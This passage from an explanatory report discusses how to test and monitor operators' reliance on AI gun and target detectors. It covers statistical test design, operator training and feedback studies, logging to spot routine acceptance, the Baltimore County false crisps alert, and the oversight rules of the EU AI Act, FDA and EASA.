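The margins are based on the assumptions that operators catch about 65% of all errors and half of those the AI made with high confidence, and that every judgement is independent. For a test to have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, operators must judge about 360 wrong detections per display. If one in ten detections is wrong, that means judging about 3,600 detections per display.

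Judgements aren't fully independent, because a stage pistol that fools one operator will probably fool others. Showing 20 errors to 24 people therefore provides less evidence than showing 480 different errors would. The four rotating batches help because they contain 80 different errors in total. The analysis should allow for differences between images as well as between operators, which usually widens the margin of error.

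One session can't show that a display is safe when the AI is confident but wrong. Even if operators catch the same share of these errors with and without explanations, a ten-point margin of error means the true share could be seriously lower with explanations. An organisation that can't run four sessions should say so in its report and watch these errors closely after installation.

In some workplaces, few alerts show a real object. If 99% of alerts are false, a block of 200 contains about two real guns, which is too few to estimate the hit rate reliably. A tester can add staged guns to compare displays in reasonable time. But operators who see a gun every few minutes will expect one, so the organisation also needs a longer check with guns appearing at their normal rate, spread over ordinary shifts.

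### What operators learn about the score

Before the test, operators need to know what a score means. "Of 100 alerts with this score, about 70 show a gun" is clearer than "70% confidence", and the developer can check whether it is true. Training should also cover what the score leaves out, such as whether the gun is a prop or belongs to a police officer. It should include some errors with high scores, so that operators see them before they work in service.

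Operators can also learn how often the system is wrong overall. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, 2020) tested this in an underwater mine detection task. When participants didn't know the system's false-alarm rate, their response bias changed with the number of false alarms. When they did know it, their bias was more consistent and they trusted the system more.

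A steady response bias is useful to a navy because two crews should treat the same shape the same way, but it doesn't mean that crews catch more errors. The stated false-alarm rate also has to be current, since a rate measured over flat sand will mislead a crew that moves to a rocky seabed.

### Feedback on decisions

Operators could also learn how reliable a score is from the outcomes of their own decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer tested such feedback with 80 students, who sorted products as intact or faulty by the length of bars on a screen. A second after each picture appeared, an aid advised them to pass or reject the product. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

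All the students practised 80 times with the aid and learned after every decision whether they had been right. In the 200 test trials, only half the students still got this feedback. The table shows sensitivity (d′). Without any aid, the students averaged 1.79.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid alone | Students with aid, no feedback | Students with aid and feedback |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
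| 70% | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

With the better aid, students who no longer got feedback did not do significantly better than students working alone, so a single block of practice was not enough. Those who kept getting feedback clearly improved, but they would have done slightly better by simply following the aid. With the weaker aid, students did worse than without one. Feedback raised students' confidence in their decisions, but it didn't improve the decisions they made with the weaker aid.

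Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, and so sometimes follow its poor advice and overrule its good advice. They recommend making clear who is responsible for what, and training operators to recognise cases that are hard for the system but easy for them. Operators of a gun detector, for example, might practise on its past errors, grouped into umbrellas, phones and props.

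General advice to be careful seems less useful. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people judged recommendations in uninhabited-vehicle missions like those described earlier. When their trust didn't match the aid's reliability, some got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't improve their use of the advice. A more transparent display did, and it also sped up decisions and reduced workload. A plausible reason is that the transparent display gave people something new to check by showing the aid's calculations, while the message only reminded them to check.

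Real operators seldom get the feedback that Wiczorek and Meyer's students had. Police may search someone after an accepted gun alert, but usually nobody investigates a rejected one. So operators learn which false alerts they accepted but not which real objects they dismissed, which could make them too sceptical over time. To correct for this, an organisation can have a second person review some rejected detections and discuss the results with operators at the end of a shift. Doroftei and colleagues found that a few short practice scenarios in the counter-drone interface exposed problems before live operations.

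### Records that show routine acceptance

After installation, the software should log every detection with its raw and displayed scores, the operator's decision, the time taken and any explanation the operator opened. It should also record the detector and display versions, so that the effects of an update aren't mistaken for a change in operators' behaviour. Doroftei and colleagues recommend that dismissing an alert automatically create a record of why the operator disregarded it, and that reviewers be able to replay the sensor views together. Entering the reason should take one tap, or hurried operators will pick whichever option is nearest.

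A log by score band can reveal over-reliance even before anyone knows which detections were right. If the calibrated score in a band is s and operators accept a share a of its detections, the share of errors they catch can't exceed

(1 − a) / (1 − s)

Suppose operators accept 97 of every 100 detections scored 0.70. About 30 of the 100 are wrong, but the operators reject only three. They therefore catch at most 10% of the errors, and less if any of the rejected detections were real.

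It is also a warning sign if acceptance rates no longer differ between high and low scores, or if decision times fall to about a glance in every score band. Speed alone isn't proof, since experienced operators recognise familiar objects quickly. Planting errors is a more direct test. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check screeners during their shifts. Other organisations could plant false detections in the same way, as long as the software withdraws them before anyone acts on them.

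The developer also has to keep checking the scores. Checking only accepted detections would bias the result, because if operators reject many false detections, the accepted ones will be real more often than all detections with the same score. Reviewers should take a random sample from each score band, including rejected detections, and judge the images without seeing the score or the operator's decision. If 78 of 100 sampled detections scored 0.90 are real, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the score is very probably too high. A new camera, a detector update or a change of season is a good reason to check sooner.

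None of these records contains an object that the detector missed and nobody noticed. Staged tests can find such misses, but staff need to run many of them. If the detector finds all 30 prop guns that staff carry past the cameras, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

### An alert that reviewers had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly holding a gun. He was holding a bag of crisps, but police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) shows that the final human check had worked.

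| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

An earlier check had failed. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds. The alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. A lower rating might have made that team look again, but it couldn't have prevented what happened after 7:06, because by then the district's reviewers had recognised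 the crisps.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that 15 people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, the Baltimore Banner reports. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police.

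The district sends such alerts to principals to keep them informed, and only its safety staff may validate or cancel them. This arrangement didn't stop a principal from acting on an old alert. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with the company's app so everyone sees the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm that school leaders had attended the original training because the district supplied no attendance records.

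A more reliable design would change the alert once a reviewer cancels it, so that anyone who opens the old link sees "cancelled" across the image at any zoom. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* quotes a statement from Omnilert that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". A test that ended when the reviewers pressed "cancel" would have counted the Baltimore County alert as a success, so testers should also have someone open a cancelled alert ten minutes later and watch what they do.

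A fuller explanation might not have helped either, since people disagreed even afterwards about what caused the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general concluded that the system had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. Either explanation might have sounded convincing beside the image, but neither shows whether the student had a gun.

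The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required staff to notify police. Unless this alert was very unusual, its 90% rating can't have meant a 90% chance of an emergency. The rating may have measured only how closely a shape resembled a gun, or it may have been badly calibrated. The published accounts don't show which, but a principal who saw the number could easily have read it as the chance of danger.

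Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a missed detection. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that Omnilert's system didn't flag the handgun used in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025. The company said the cameras couldn't see the weapon. A score or explanation couldn't have helped operators in that case because there was no detection to show them.

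### What regulators require

The main EU requirements for such displays are in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which apply to systems classed as high-risk. Article 13 requires a developer to give the organisation using the system enough information to interpret its output, including its tested accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that operators can oversee it, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article prescribes a confidence score or a heat map, so evidence from a test like the one above could help a developer justify either.

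These articles do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some policing and border-control systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

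Annex III doesn't list gun detection, so a school or its supplier would have to determine whether a particular system counts as high-risk. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as a navy's mine-hunting display.

The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians falls outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. According to the transcript of the 29 January version in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's suggestions.

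Adding an explanation to a decision aid for urgent use doesn't exempt it from the FDA's medical device rules. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however much time clinicians have. For software that does allow time for review, the FDA recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first, making more detail available as needed, and pointing out missing or corrupted inputs. The guidance isn't binding and covers only medicine, but its reasoning applies to any operator who has a few seconds to read an explanation.

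Aviation rules are less settled. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers explainability and human oversight. A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

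EASA separates explanations for developers from "operational" explanations for the people who use a system. In its guidance, it expects developers to decide when an operational explanation should appear, based partly on how urgent the situation is. Developers could therefore show a score during an alert and a fuller explanation afterwards. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".
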